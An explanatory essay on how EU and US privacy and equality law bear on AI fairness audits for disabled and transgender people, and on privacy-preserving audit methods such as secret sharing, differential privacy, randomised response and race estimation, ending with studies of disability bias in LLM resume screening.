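The French rail company SNCF Connect required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought a ticket online. Mousse, an association that defends LGBT people's rights, complained to the French privacy regulator. When that failed, it went to the Conseil d'État, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the EU. According to the court's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), the company wanted the title to personalise its messages, but the judges found that it did not need this to fulfil a transport contract, because it could greet every customer with the same neutral phrase.

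The company also could not rely on its legitimate interest if it didn't tell customers what that interest was, if it processed more data than the interest strictly required, or if customers' rights outweighed the interest, particularly where there was a risk of discrimination based on gender identity.

Under the Mousse ruling, whether a company may collect data depends on its purpose, so the ruling doesn't rule out every question about gender. A railway that wanted to check whether its fraud controls wrongly flagged transgender passengers would need to know the gender identity of some passengers. It would struggle to justify requiring every passenger to answer, and a choice between "Monsieur" and "Madame" wouldn't show who was transgender anyway.

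The second case, Deldits, began in Hungary. An Iranian whom the court calls VP obtained refugee status there in 2014 by showing, with medical certificates, that he was a transgender man. The authorities still entered him in the asylum register as female. In 2022 he asked them to correct the entry, but they refused because he had not proved that he had had surgery.

According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), whether a gender entry is accurate depends on why the authority collected it. If the purpose was to identify the person, the entry appears to refer to the gender in which that person lives. Hungary could not use its lack of a legal procedure for recognising a change of gender as an excuse. An authority may ask for reasonable evidence, such as a medical certificate, but never proof of surgery.

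A label that is accurate for one purpose can be wrong for another. A record of sex at birth may suit a study of inherited disease, but it is the wrong label for an auditor testing whether face recognition fails trans men.

The right to correction has proved hard to enforce. The summary in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025) describes data that were incorrect when first entered in the register. Szabó (2026), in *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register*, reports that Hungary's supreme court later rejected the claim of a transgender woman whose entry in another register, of personal data and addresses, had been copied from her birth record. The judges reasoned that this register reproduces sex at birth, so an entry matching the birth record can't be inaccurate.

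Szabó, who advised the woman's lawyer, thinks the decision breaches EU law. He argues that officials use the register to identify people in daily life, which is harder when an entry contradicts how someone lives. His argument fits the European court's reasoning better than the Hungarian judges' answer does, because their answer would let a government avoid the Deldits ruling by copying one register from another.

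His proposed solution, however, would create a privacy risk. The birth registry would keep the sex recorded at birth, while the identity register would show the person's current gender. Anyone able to compare the two could list the people whose entries differ, much as the simulated attacker did with two American censuses.

### Why equal averages don't satisfy equality law

Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness for People with Disabilities?*, argue that disability needs a different approach to AI fairness from other protected characteristics. Most fairness tests check whether groups get equal results. British equality law goes further by giving disabled people a right to reasonable adjustments. An employer must change its usual procedure for a disabled applicant if the procedure puts that person at a substantial disadvantage and the change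 is reasonable. In Trewin's example, an applicant slowed by an inaccessible test could ask for extra time even if disabled applicants as a whole did as well as everyone else.

A good audit result is therefore no defence against such a claim, and the applicant does not have to wait for an audit. Data protection law lets her request the data behind her score, and it requires organisations to assess the dangers of high-risk processing before they start it. Binns and Kirkham think disabled people's organisations could use the two laws together to challenge harmful systems and influence how other systems work.

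A total ban on collecting disability data would hurt the people it was meant to protect, because an employer can't adjust a test for someone without learning that they need the adjustment. But the employer only has to know what to change, and only the people arranging the test have to be told, whereas a bias audit requires comparable labels for hundreds of people.

### What American employers may ask

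The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) restricts questions about disability according to the stage of hiring. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Modifications to the Regulations Implementing Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act* (2026) describes the rules:

| Stage | May the employer ask about disability? |
|---|---|
| Before a job offer | No, though it may ask whether the applicant can do the job |
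| After a conditional offer | Yes, if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job |
| After work begins | Only if the question is job-related and consistent with business necessity |

The first rule protects applicants from recruiters who would reject them for a truthful answer. It also prevents an auditor of hiring software from learning how many applicants were disabled, which the auditor needs to compare hiring rates. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 20 jobs, and the employer learns after making its offers that one of the 20 people hired is disabled. If 50 of the applicants were disabled, it hired 2% of disabled people and 2% of everyone else. If 200 were disabled, it hired 0.5% of them and about 2.4% of the others. The answers given after the offers are the same in both cases, so the auditor can't use them to tell whether disabled applicants were hired at a lower rate.

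British law has a similar ban on health questions before a job offer but makes an exception for monitoring diversity. The ADA has no such exception, but for years American regulators interpreted it as allowing one. Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal contractors to take active steps to employ disabled people. In 2013 the Department of Labor told them to invite every applicant to fill in Form CC-305, which offered three answers: yes to a present or past disability, no, and "I do not want to answer". Contractors also had to repeat the invitation to employees every five years, keep figures on disabled applicants and hires, and compare their workforce with a goal of 7% disabled staff in each job group.

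In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Labor proposed to withdraw the *Voluntary Self‐Identification of Disability Form*, the figures and the goal. It received 651 comments and went ahead largely as planned. According to the notice on the form, the final rule came out on 21 August 2026 and the form was discontinued on 21 September.

### The argument over the contractor form

The department based its decision on the wording of the ADA, under which an employer "shall not" ask applicants whether they are disabled. On this reading, asking is prohibited even if applicants can decline to answer. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the ADA at work, had taken the opposite view in its guidance, which exempted invitations made under Section 503 from the ban.

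A federal appeals court upheld the 2013 rule in 2014. The department replies that the court gave weight to the agency's interpretation, as judges then had to, and that the Supreme Court has since ended this practice.

The plain text favours the department, but its case has weak points. Two rulings it cites to show that it makes no difference whether answering is voluntary concerned employees who had spoken up unprompted, and neither involved a form like CC-305. Congressional committee reports also suggested that lawmakers did not intend the ban to cover data gathered for Section 503. The department dismisses these reports because Congress did not enact them.

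Opinions on the form's usefulness were also divided. One disabled commenter called its data unreliable because many people with less visible disabilities, including the commenter, often chose not to disclose them. The commenter added that employers treated the goal as a "box-checking exercise". The employers' association DirectEmployers (2026) nevertheless asked the department to keep a more flexible version of all three elements. It also corrected the department's claim that the goal required applicants to reveal a specific medical condition, which the form never asked for. In *On Labor Day, AAPD Strongly Condemns Department of Labor Actions*, Davidson (2026) objected on behalf of the American Association of People with Disabilities that the government was removing tools that give disabled workers equal opportunity.

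The form used a single label for every disability, which seriously limited its value for auditing hiring software. But it was one of the few sources of disability labels for rejected applicants, and a question asked only after a job offer can't replace it.

The department says it is not prohibiting contractors from using their own judgement about questions that comply with the ADA. Employment lawyers interpret the rule more strictly. The law firm Seyfarth reads it as prohibiting invitations to self-identify for Section 503 purposes unless the employer has a separate purpose that the ADA allows. *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability* (Goldstein, 2026) describes the rule as eliminating the collection of disability information from applicants and employees.

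A contractor has good reason to be cautious. When the form was compulsory, a contractor sued under the ADA could at least respond that a federal regulation required the question. A contractor that asks now does so voluntarily and goes against the published legal opinion of the department that oversees it.

That oversight has weakened. In *Disability Employment*, released in October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, recommended closer monitoring of contractors. The department has no plans to restart its routine audits, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Labor has mostly stopped checking whether federal contractors are following disability rules*. It suggests that contractors make sure their application systems work with screen readers. This needs no labels and would have helped the applicants in Trewin's example, but an employer that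 does it still won't know whether its software rejects disabled applicants for other reasons.

### New York City's audit without disability

New York City requires bias audits of hiring software but leaves disability out of them. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor computes an impact ratio for each group:

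$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, although the employer may then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

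A hiring tool could reject every screen reader user and still have an impact ratio of 1 for each group in the published audit table, because the table has no disability category. The ADA partly justifies this omission, since a city that required disability figures would push employers to ask a question that federal law restricts. No federal statute restricts questions about gender identity in the same way, yet the audit has no transgender category either. Adding one might change little, because the city's rules let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

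### How much of the reluctance comes from privacy law?

The claim that privacy law forbids fairness testing runs together bans, conditions and fears:

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Using special category data without an exception; demanding a customer's gender for a purpose that doesn't need it | Asking applicants about disability before an offer, with a disputed exception for affirmative action |
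| Allowed under conditions | Testing for bias under Article 4a; using labels that people freely agreed to share | Asking about disability after a conditional offer; asking customers, subject to state privacy laws |
| Lawful but often avoided | Testing systems that are not high-risk | Asking staff about gender identity; measuring a gap without a plan to close it |

None of the bans prohibits testing itself, and volunteers can supply the labels for some tests, as they did for speech recognition. The legal difficulty is greatest when an auditor needs labels for the same people an organisation is making decisions about, as in hiring and benefits.

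Much of the remaining reluctance has little to do with privacy. Practitioners told Andrus and colleagues that companies also fear an audit will supply evidence for a lawsuit. Article 4a removes a privacy obstacle but does not address this fear. For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, it expressly imposes no duty to look for bias. A company that does not want to find bias can therefore still decline to test, although it can no longer cite the GDPR so easily as the reason.

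*Article 10* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) will require developers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data, take measures against it, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. The Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems intended for public authorities that are already in use by then have until August 2030. Once these duties apply, a developer of hiring software with no data on disabled applicants may have to record that as a shortcoming and explain how to address it.

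## Can a gap be measured without anyone seeing the labels?

A developer with no data on disabled applicants could try to collect labels without seeing them. Applicants could give their labels to an outside body or split them between two organisations, or their phones could scramble the labels before sending them. These methods work well for large groups, but some of these methods make the gap undetectable for a group as small as transgender people.

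### A third party that returns only totals

The simplest arrangement uses a trusted third party, an outside organisation that holds the labels and tells the company only the totals for each group. Suppose a bank wants to test its loan model. Customers tell a university whether they are disabled, using a random customer number instead of a name. The bank then sends the university its decision for each number. The university matches the two lists and replies that the bank refused 150 of 600 disabled customers and 1,800 of 9,400 others. The bank learns that the gap is about 6 percentage points, but not who is disabled.

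Group totals can be enough to support a legal case. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated a fraud model for childcare allowances in 2021. The institute had no access to the model or its data, only counts of the model's decisions for each gender group. These counts became evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government.

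But totals rarely show why a gap exists. Apple's researchers, for example, needed the recordings to distinguish the two faults that affected people who stammer. Zaccour and her co-authors therefore want published totals to supplement auditors' access to individual records, not replace it.

Airbnb had an outside body supply labels as well as hold them. According to *Privacy Aware Experimentation over Sensitive Groups* (Friedberg and Rogers, 2022), the company gave an independent council its users' names and profile pictures, and the council recorded the race it perceived. Airbnb wanted to know whether hosts rejected some guests more often because of race, so perceived race was the right label. A council could not identify most disabled people or transgender people from photographs.

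Before anyone combined the labels with booking records, Airbnb made the records less precise, until each one was identical for at least a set number of users. Friedberg and Rogers warn that repeating this procedure with different details could still identify someone.

The third party is also a weak point. It holds every label in readable form, so a thief or a prosecutor could get them all from one organisation.

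### Splitting each label in two

Multi-party computation removes that weak point by letting several organisations compute a result together without showing each other their data. One version, secret sharing, needs only addition. A disabled applicant counts as 1 and anyone else as 0. The applicant's phone picks a random number from 0 to 99 and sends it to the employer. It sends a charity a second number, chosen so that the last two digits of the sum give the applicant's value, 01 or 00.

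| Applicant | Label | Employer's share | Charity's share | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 37 | 64 | Yes |
| B | 0 | 82 | 18 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 5 | 96 | No |
| D | 0 | 61 | 39 | No |
| E | 1 | 90 | 11 | Yes |
| Last two digits of total | 3 | 75 | 28 | |

Neither organisation can read a label. The employer holds 37 for applicant A, but the phone was equally likely to pick 37 whether or not A was disabled. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026), which uses the same technique on medical data, explains that any single share is equally random whatever the secret is.

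To count the disabled applicants, each organisation adds up its own column and keeps the last two digits. The employer gets 75 and the charity 28. These add up to 103, and the last two digits are 03, so there are three disabled applicants. For the rejected applicants A, B and E, the employer's shares give 9 and the charity's give 93, which add up to 102, so the employer has rejected two of the three disabled applicants and one of the two others. Real systems replace 100 with a much larger number so that large totals don't come out wrong.

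In this example the charity has to know whom the employer rejected. The two organisations could hide that as well, but they would then have to exchange messages to multiply hidden numbers. Adding hidden numbers doesn't require such an exchange, as *Blind Justice* (2018) explains. In the paper's design, a user splits a label such as race between a regulator and the company that owns a model.

The Boston Women's Workforce Council already uses the method to measure pay gaps by gender and race without requiring any employer to reveal its payroll. He and colleagues favour it for fairness monitoring because it adds no error to the totals, which helps when samples are small.

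The protection fails if the two organisations pool their shares, or if a court can order both to hand them over. Using more organisations helps, because an attacker who is missing even one share learns nothing about the label.

It also matters who splits the label. In He and colleagues' procedure, the third party receives the candidate's answer, *x*, and creates the shares from a random number, *r*:

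$$c_1 = x + r \qquad c_2 = x - r \qquad \frac{c_1 + c_2}{2} = x$$

Unless this happens on the candidate's own device, the third party handles a readable label, if only briefly, and the candidate has to trust it not to keep the answer.

*Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) proposes a similar system for hiring, in which the third party also collects the data, to ease applicants' fears that the employer will misuse them. It reads the AI Act's original exception for bias testing as covering only the stages before a system goes into use. Article 4a has since extended the exception to organisations that use AI systems, but it bars other parties from accessing the labels. An employer would have to argue that holding a share that reveals nothing by itself doesn't count as access.

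### What an exact total gives away

Secret sharing protects the labels during the calculation, but it doesn't stop the result from revealing them. *PRECAD* (2021) states that the organisations learn nothing "except what the aggregate statistic" reveals. When a group is small, that statistic can reveal every label. Suppose an employer rejected exactly three people, and the calculation shows that there were three disabled applicants, all of them rejected. The employer knows whom it rejected, so it now knows that all three are disabled.

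Larger groups become vulnerable when a company publishes many totals. Friedberg and Rogers, who worked at LinkedIn, note that companies may run hundreds of experiments a day on the same users, whose race and gender rarely change. With enough accurate results, someone could reconstruct many of the labels, as an attacker can rebuild census records from published tables.

### Adding noise to a count

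Differential privacy limits what a result can reveal by making it slightly wrong at random. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one person's data. A procedure *M* satisfies differential privacy if, for every set of possible results *S*,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D') \in S)$$

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect people better. If ε is 0.5, changing one person's label can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely, so anyone who reads the result can learn only a little about that person from it, whatever else they know.

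For a single count, the standard method, set out in *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (2024), is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and produces large values only rarely:

$$\text{published count} = \text{true count} + \text{Lap}(1/\varepsilon)$$

The typical size of the error (its standard deviation) is √2/ε:

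| ε | Most that one label can multiply a result's probability | Typical error in a count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 28 people |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.8 people |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.4 people |
| 4.5 | 90 | 0.3 people |

The error doesn't depend on the size of the group. With ε at 0.5, an error of 2.8 people changes the failure rate of a group of 1,000 by 0.28 percentage points, but changes the rate of a group of 20 by 14 points. For the three rejected applicants, the error would be nearly as large as the count itself, which would protect them but make the published count useless.

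Each new result weakens the privacy protection. Under the simplest rule, the values of ε add up, so twelve monthly audits at 0.5 come to 6. At that level, one person's label could make a set of results about 400 times as likely. A company can reduce ε for each audit, which makes every result less accurate, or it can run fewer audits.

### How much noise can an audit tolerate?

He et al., citing Zaccour's study, report that fairness estimates are reliable with ε at about 0.5 for a sample of 1,000, or about 0.05 for a sample of more than 5,000. Zaccour's study uses a looser standard than the word "reliable" suggests.

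Zaccour and her co-authors trained one model to predict reoffending in Georgia and another to predict public health insurance coverage in New York. They imagined an auditor who receives only noisy counts of right and wrong predictions for each racial group. They then checked how often the auditor's estimate fell within the 95% range obtained from the full data without noise. Each row gives the lowest and highest results across the two models, in versions with small and large racial gaps:

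| People in the audit | ε | Estimates within the noise-free range |
|---|---|---|
| Full samples (7,750 and 66,525) | 0.5 | 100% |
| Full samples | 0.05 | 63–99% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 26–97% |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 6–45% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 8–63% |

Zaccour and colleagues use "reliable" to mean that the auditor would be unlikely to draw the wrong conclusion, such as finding bias against the wrong group. The estimated size of the gap could still be far off. Noise explains only part of this error, since estimates from small samples often fell outside the range even without noise.

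The groups in the study were also large. Black and Native American people, the smaller group in the New York data, made up about a fifth of the sample, or roughly 200 people in every 1,000. A sample of 1,000 would contain about five transgender people, so an audit would need labels for about 40,000 people to include 200. The researchers warn against very low values of ε when one group is much smaller than the other.

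They also tested synthetic data, artificial records that software generates to resemble real ones. Whenever the real data contained a gap, the synthetic records made it look smaller. Records from one generator, which has differential privacy built in, showed equal treatment every time, however large the real gap. An organisation that relies on Article 4a must explain why synthetic data would not be enough, and these results would help it do so.

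### Scrambling each answer at the source

To add noise to a total, someone first has to compute the true total. Randomised response avoids this by adding the noise to each person's answer. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) traces the method to Warner, who introduced it for surveys in 1965. In a modern version, the person's phone sends the true answer with probability

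$$t = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and the opposite answer otherwise. With ε at 1, it tells the truth 73% of the time. Suppose that 1% of a service's 100,000 users belong to a group and that everyone answers. On average, the company receives these records:

| | Recorded as members | Recorded as non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 members | 731 | 269 |
| 99,000 other people | 26,625 | 72,375 |
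| Everyone | 27,356 | 72,644 |

The phones record about 27% of users as members, but under 3% of those users are members, so anyone with the label can plausibly deny it. Accidental errors have the same effect on a small group, but here the company knows exactly how often the deliberate errors occur.

The drawback is that the company can greatly underestimate a gap. Suppose its system fails 20% of members and 10% of everyone else. The failure rate is 10.27% for people recorded as members and 10.04% for people recorded as non-members, so a true gap of 10 points looks like 0.23 points.

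Friedberg and Rogers show how to correct this. The measured gap shrinks by a factor equal to the share of real members among recorded members, minus their share among recorded non-members:

$$\frac{731}{27{,}356} - \frac{269}{72{,}644} \approx 0.0267 - 0.0037 = 0.0230$$

Dividing 0.23 by 0.023 gives the true 10 points. The company can't count the real members directly, but it can estimate their share of all users, *p*, from the share recorded as members, *m*:

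$$p = \frac{m-(1-t)}{2t-1} = \frac{0.27356-0.26894}{0.46212} \approx 0.01$$

The correction gives the right answer on average, but dividing by 0.023 multiplies chance variation, as well as the gap, by about 43. With 100,000 users, chance typically moves the measured gap by about 0.21 points, which becomes more than 9 points after correction. If the company reported a gap of 10 points, give or take 18, the true gap might be 28 points, or the system might work better for members than for everyone else. With accurate labels for the same users, the margin would be 2.5 points.

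Even that calculation assumes the company knows the group's prevalence from another source. If it has to estimate this from the scrambled answers, the 95% range for prevalence is about 0.4% to 1.6%.

### Why small groups pay more for the same protection

The same scrambling does much less damage to a measurement of a large group. This table keeps ε at 1 and the true gap at 10 points. The last two columns show how many people must answer for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level:

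| Group's share of users | Gap before correction | People needed, accurate labels | People needed, scrambled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.6 points | 390 | 1,900 |
| 13.9% (disabled people in the American Community Survey) | 2.5 points | 980 | 6,100 |
| 1% | 0.23 points | 12,600 | 680,000 |
| 0.5% (roughly the transgender share) | 0.12 points | 25,000 | 2.7 million |

Scrambling labels to protect privacy multiplies the number of people needed to measure a gap by about five for a group that makes up half of users, and by more than 100 for transgender people. Halving a small group's share doubles the number needed if labels are accurate but quadruples it if they are scrambled, because there are half as many members and each person recorded as a member is also about half as likely to be one.

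Juarez and Korolova (2022), in *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, found the same pattern in a method for models that learn from data on people's phones. They conclude that privacy need not conflict with finding gaps, and their calculations support this for race and gender on services with many millions of users. But the error grew rapidly for groups that made up less than 1% of users.

Their method also scrambles each person's results, because results can reveal a label. If a speech recogniser gets 60% of someone's words wrong, the company may guess that the person has dysarthria, however well it has scrambled the answer about disability. Friedberg and Rogers scramble only the label, reasoning that the company already knows the results. This makes the measurement more accurate, but the company may still be able to guess the label from the results.

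A small group's failure rate is far more accurate if noise is added to the total instead of to each person's answer. In the example with 1,000 members, adding noise to the total with ε at 1 would typically change the group's failure rate by 0.14 percentage points, provided the size of the group is public. The typical error after scrambling and correcting individual answers was more than 9 points. With secret sharing, no third party has to see the labels, because each organisation can add noise to its own subtotal before the subtotals are combined. Users then have to trust the two organisations not to collude, whereas with randomised response they only have to trust the maker of the software on their phone.

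### Two systems in use

Apple has used differential privacy to look for bias in a feature that lets people add a driving licence or other state identity card to their iPhone. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* describes how Apple computes statistics on users' phones and adds noise, so that no central file of their demographic data exists. Users choose whether to take part, and Apple keeps the data for 90 days. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that counts Apple among its partners, asked outside experts to assess the approach. The experts approved of several of these choices but said protecting the data was not enough to prevent the harms of collecting it, let alone those of biased algorithms.

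LinkedIn's paper *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the company's own system, which tests for gaps by race and ethnicity. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's American members have stated their race in a voluntary survey, and the company relies on estimates for the rest. Two internal teams carry out each test, a testing team that handles the data on race and a product team that holds the AI system's results.

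1. The testing team uses census tables to estimate each member's race from their surname and location. The estimate consists of six probabilities, one for each category.
2. It scrambles the survey answers by randomised response with ε at 4.5, which changes 5.26% of them, and adds them to the estimates. It also blurs the most confident estimates, so that nobody can pick out the survey answers by their certainty.
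3. Each team encrypts the members' identity numbers with its own key, and then encrypts the other team's encrypted numbers. The order of the keys makes no difference, so a member gets the same code on both lists. The testing team matches the codes and then deletes them.
4. The product team encrypts its results with homomorphic encryption, which allows the testing team to add them up without reading them.
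5. The product team decrypts the combined figures and learns the average for each group.

Members count towards each group in proportion to their probabilities. Let $v_i$ be the result for member *i* and $P_{ij}$ the estimated probability that this member belongs to group *j*. The group's average is

$$\text{average}_j = \frac{\sum_i P_{ij}\,v_i}{\sum_i P_{ij}}$$

A member with a 70% chance of being Hispanic therefore counts as 0.7 of a person in the Hispanic average.

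LinkedIn has reported results for two systems. In the first, which ranks members, it compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else and found no sign that either group was ranked unfairly in the top six positions. In the second, which recommends items to members, the quality of recommendations did not differ significantly between the six racial groups.

These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they may appear. Members whose names and addresses fit several groups count towards all of them, which makes real gaps look smaller. The margins of error don't account for errors in the estimates of race. LinkedIn reports a disparity only when the groups' margins of error don't all overlap, so it can miss statistically significant differences between groups whose margins overlap slightly. In the second test, every group scored below 80% of the system's overall average,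 probably because LinkedIn had excluded members outside the United States and in some states with stricter privacy laws.

The encryption itself worked. On artificial data with known gaps, the system recovered every gap to within 0.0003. But it was expensive to build, and Osoba and colleagues say testing it cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable system run by one team.

### Adapting LinkedIn's system to disability or gender identity

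The encryption would work for any label. But nobody can estimate from a surname whether someone is transgender or uses a screen reader, so those labels would have to come from voluntary answers alone.

Suppose a platform with 10 million members gets answers from 6% of them, and 0.5% of those who answer are transgender. That gives 600,000 answers, 3,000 of them from transgender people. If the platform scrambled the yes-or-no answers with ε at 4.5, the value LinkedIn uses for race, only about 1% of answers would change. But about 6,600 other members would then be recorded as transgender, along with about 2,970 transgender members. More than two thirds of the people recorded as transgender would be mislabeled, and a 10-point gap between transgender and other members would look like 3 points before correction.

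The platform would do better to split the answers between two organisations and add noise to the totals. With 3,000 transgender members and ε at 0.5, the noise would typically change their measured failure rate by about 0.1 percentage points. The platform could run several audits before the noise affected the result more than chance variation.

It should also avoid storing a list of scrambled labels. Friedberg and Rogers had proposed storing one because a company can reuse the same scrambled answers in any number of tests without revealing more about anyone's group. The team that built LinkedIn's system rejected the idea, partly because it would attach lasting and sometimes false labels to members. Such labels could be dangerous if they recorded gender identity. With ε at 1, more than a quarter of all users would have a stored record labeling them transgender, and a hostile official might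 not care that most of those records were false.

LinkedIn does not run tests on groups below a minimum size. A platform that applied this rule to gender identity with a minimum of 50, for example, would need about 10,000 people to answer before it could expect any result for transgender members.

Disability raises a further problem because it has no definition as settled as the US government's standard categories for race, which LinkedIn could adopt. Osoba and colleagues doubt the value of measuring fairness for a trait that decision-makers and the people affected define differently. Asking about a specific need, such as a screen reader, would avoid part of the dispute, but the group would be smaller, so the same privacy protection would reduce accuracy more.

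Encryption can't supply the labels of people who don't answer. LinkedIn found that members who had stated their race differed systematically from those who had not. When it tried to correct for this statistically, it could recover the direction of a bias but not its size.

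## How much can be learned with no labels from users?

An auditor can test a system without labels from users by estimating who belongs to a group, submitting data for invented people, or having volunteers stand in for users. These methods spare users the risk of disclosure, but most of them measure something narrower than whether the system fails disabled or transgender users more often.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

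US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but it also generally forbids them to record an applicant's race unless the loan is a mortgage. Regulators therefore estimate race from surnames and addresses, as they did in a series of car loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have since considered the same approach, and LinkedIn's tests start from a similar estimate.

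The usual method combines two facts from the census. Let $a_k$ be the share of people with a given surname who belong to racial group *k*, and let $b_k$ be the share of that group who live in a given area. For someone with that surname in that area, Bayes' rule gives the probability of belonging to one particular group, *j*:

$$\text{probability of group } j = \frac{a_j\,b_j}{\sum_k a_k\,b_k}$$

Suppose that 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the area. The probability that a resident with that surname is Black is then (0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67%.

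Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version that also uses first names. They applied it to 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race when they registered, and gave each voter the most probable label. Only 65% of Black voters were labeled "Black", and 32% were labeled "white".

The researchers then assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. They compared each group's average with that of white voters:

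| Group | Gap with self-reported race | Gap expected from mixed-up groups alone | Gap with estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

The middle column shows the familiar effect of wrong labels: mixing up the groups shrinks every gap.

With the actual premiums, however, the estimated gap for Black voters was 29% too large. The errors depended on where people lived, because the method tends to assign people to the largest group in their neighbourhood. The estimated label "Black" therefore partly reflected living in a mostly Black area, and premiums also vary by area. After adjustment for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with estimated race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

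An auditor who has only the estimates can't tell whether they make a gap look too large or too small, so some statisticians calculate the range of gaps consistent with the data. Xin and colleagues recommend using estimated race for diagnosis and not as a definitive measure of discrimination. That seems right, because a regulator can use such estimates to decide where to investigate, but they are a weak basis for a fine.

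### Why disability and gender identity have no equivalent

Surnames help predict race because families pass on both, and addresses help because many American neighbourhoods are segregated. Surnames reveal little about disability or transgender identity, because disabled and transgender people are born into families with every kind of surname. Addresses reveal little more. If 25% of a district's residents were disabled, an auditor who labelled every resident "disabled" would be wrong about 75% of them. In a district with four times the usual share of transgender residents, about 98% of residents would still not be transgender.

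To guess better, the auditor would need personal clues, such as a prescription or a changed first name, and some of these are quite accurate. Better guesses about gender identity would improve an audit, as better guesses about race do, but they would also out more people. For example, a bank could search its records for customers who had changed their name from Daniel to Danielle. The search would find some transgender customers, and the bank would then hold a list of people who may never have told it that they were transgender.

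The audit would also be poor, because it would miss transgender customers who had left no such trail. Tomasev and colleagues don't rule out proxies where the data provide enough context, but they warn that the definition of a proxy group can contain harmful stereotypes. For example, an auditor who used purchases to identify transgender customers would first have to decide what transgender people buy.

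### Changing one detail of an application

In a paired-input test, researchers send a system two inputs that differ only in a sign of identity and compare the results. Economists have long tested human employers this way, using invented applicants, so nobody has to disclose anything.

In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) started with the CV of one of the researchers, a disabled graduate student in computer science. They made longer versions by adding four items that referred to disability: a leadership award for which the student had been a finalist, a $2,000 scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organisation. Together, these items made up less than 7% of the CV.

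The researchers wrote six longer versions of the CV, five naming a particular disability and one using only the word "disability". They asked GPT-4 to rank each version ten times against the CV without the four items, for a research job at a software company. They also tried a customised GPT-4 told to avoid prejudice against disabled people and to apply principles of disability justice.

| Disability named in the longer CV | Times GPT-4 ranked it first | Times the customised GPT-4 ranked it first |
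|---|---|---|
| Disability in general | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

The longer CV contained more achievements, so a fair recruiter should have preferred it every time. GPT-4 chose it in only a quarter of the comparisons. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 did not penalise additional awards unrelated to disability, so the extra length doesn't explain the result. The custom instructions helped a lot for deafness but did nothing for depression.

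GPT-4 also generated explanations for its rankings. It described the autism CV as having "less emphasis on leadership roles", although this was the CV with the additional leadership award. Such explanations are suggestive, but they may not describe what actually produced the rankings.

The test used one CV and one job. GPT-4 was also inconsistent when disability wasn't a factor, rating two identical CVs as tied only seven times out of ten. The results show that a leading model of early 2024 could mark people down for awards connected with disability, but they don't show how today's models behave.

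### What newer tests have found

Later tests are much larger. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), for example, uses 24,024 pairs of candidates for 6,006 real job postings to test for racial bias. The candidates in each pair differ only in their names, which suggest that one is Black and the other white. Names don't show whether a candidate is deaf, so tests for disability bias have to mention the disability or something that implies it.

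In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) gave five small language models three candidates who were identical except for their answer to a form's disability question (yes, no, or "I do not want to answer"). American federal contractors had to offer applicants the same three choices until this year. Across 16 occupations, all five models most often picked the candidate who answered no. Two models preferred the candidate who declined to answer over the one who answered yes, while GPT-4o-mini did the opposite. Declining to answer therefore doesn't reliably protect applicants if hiring software can see the form.

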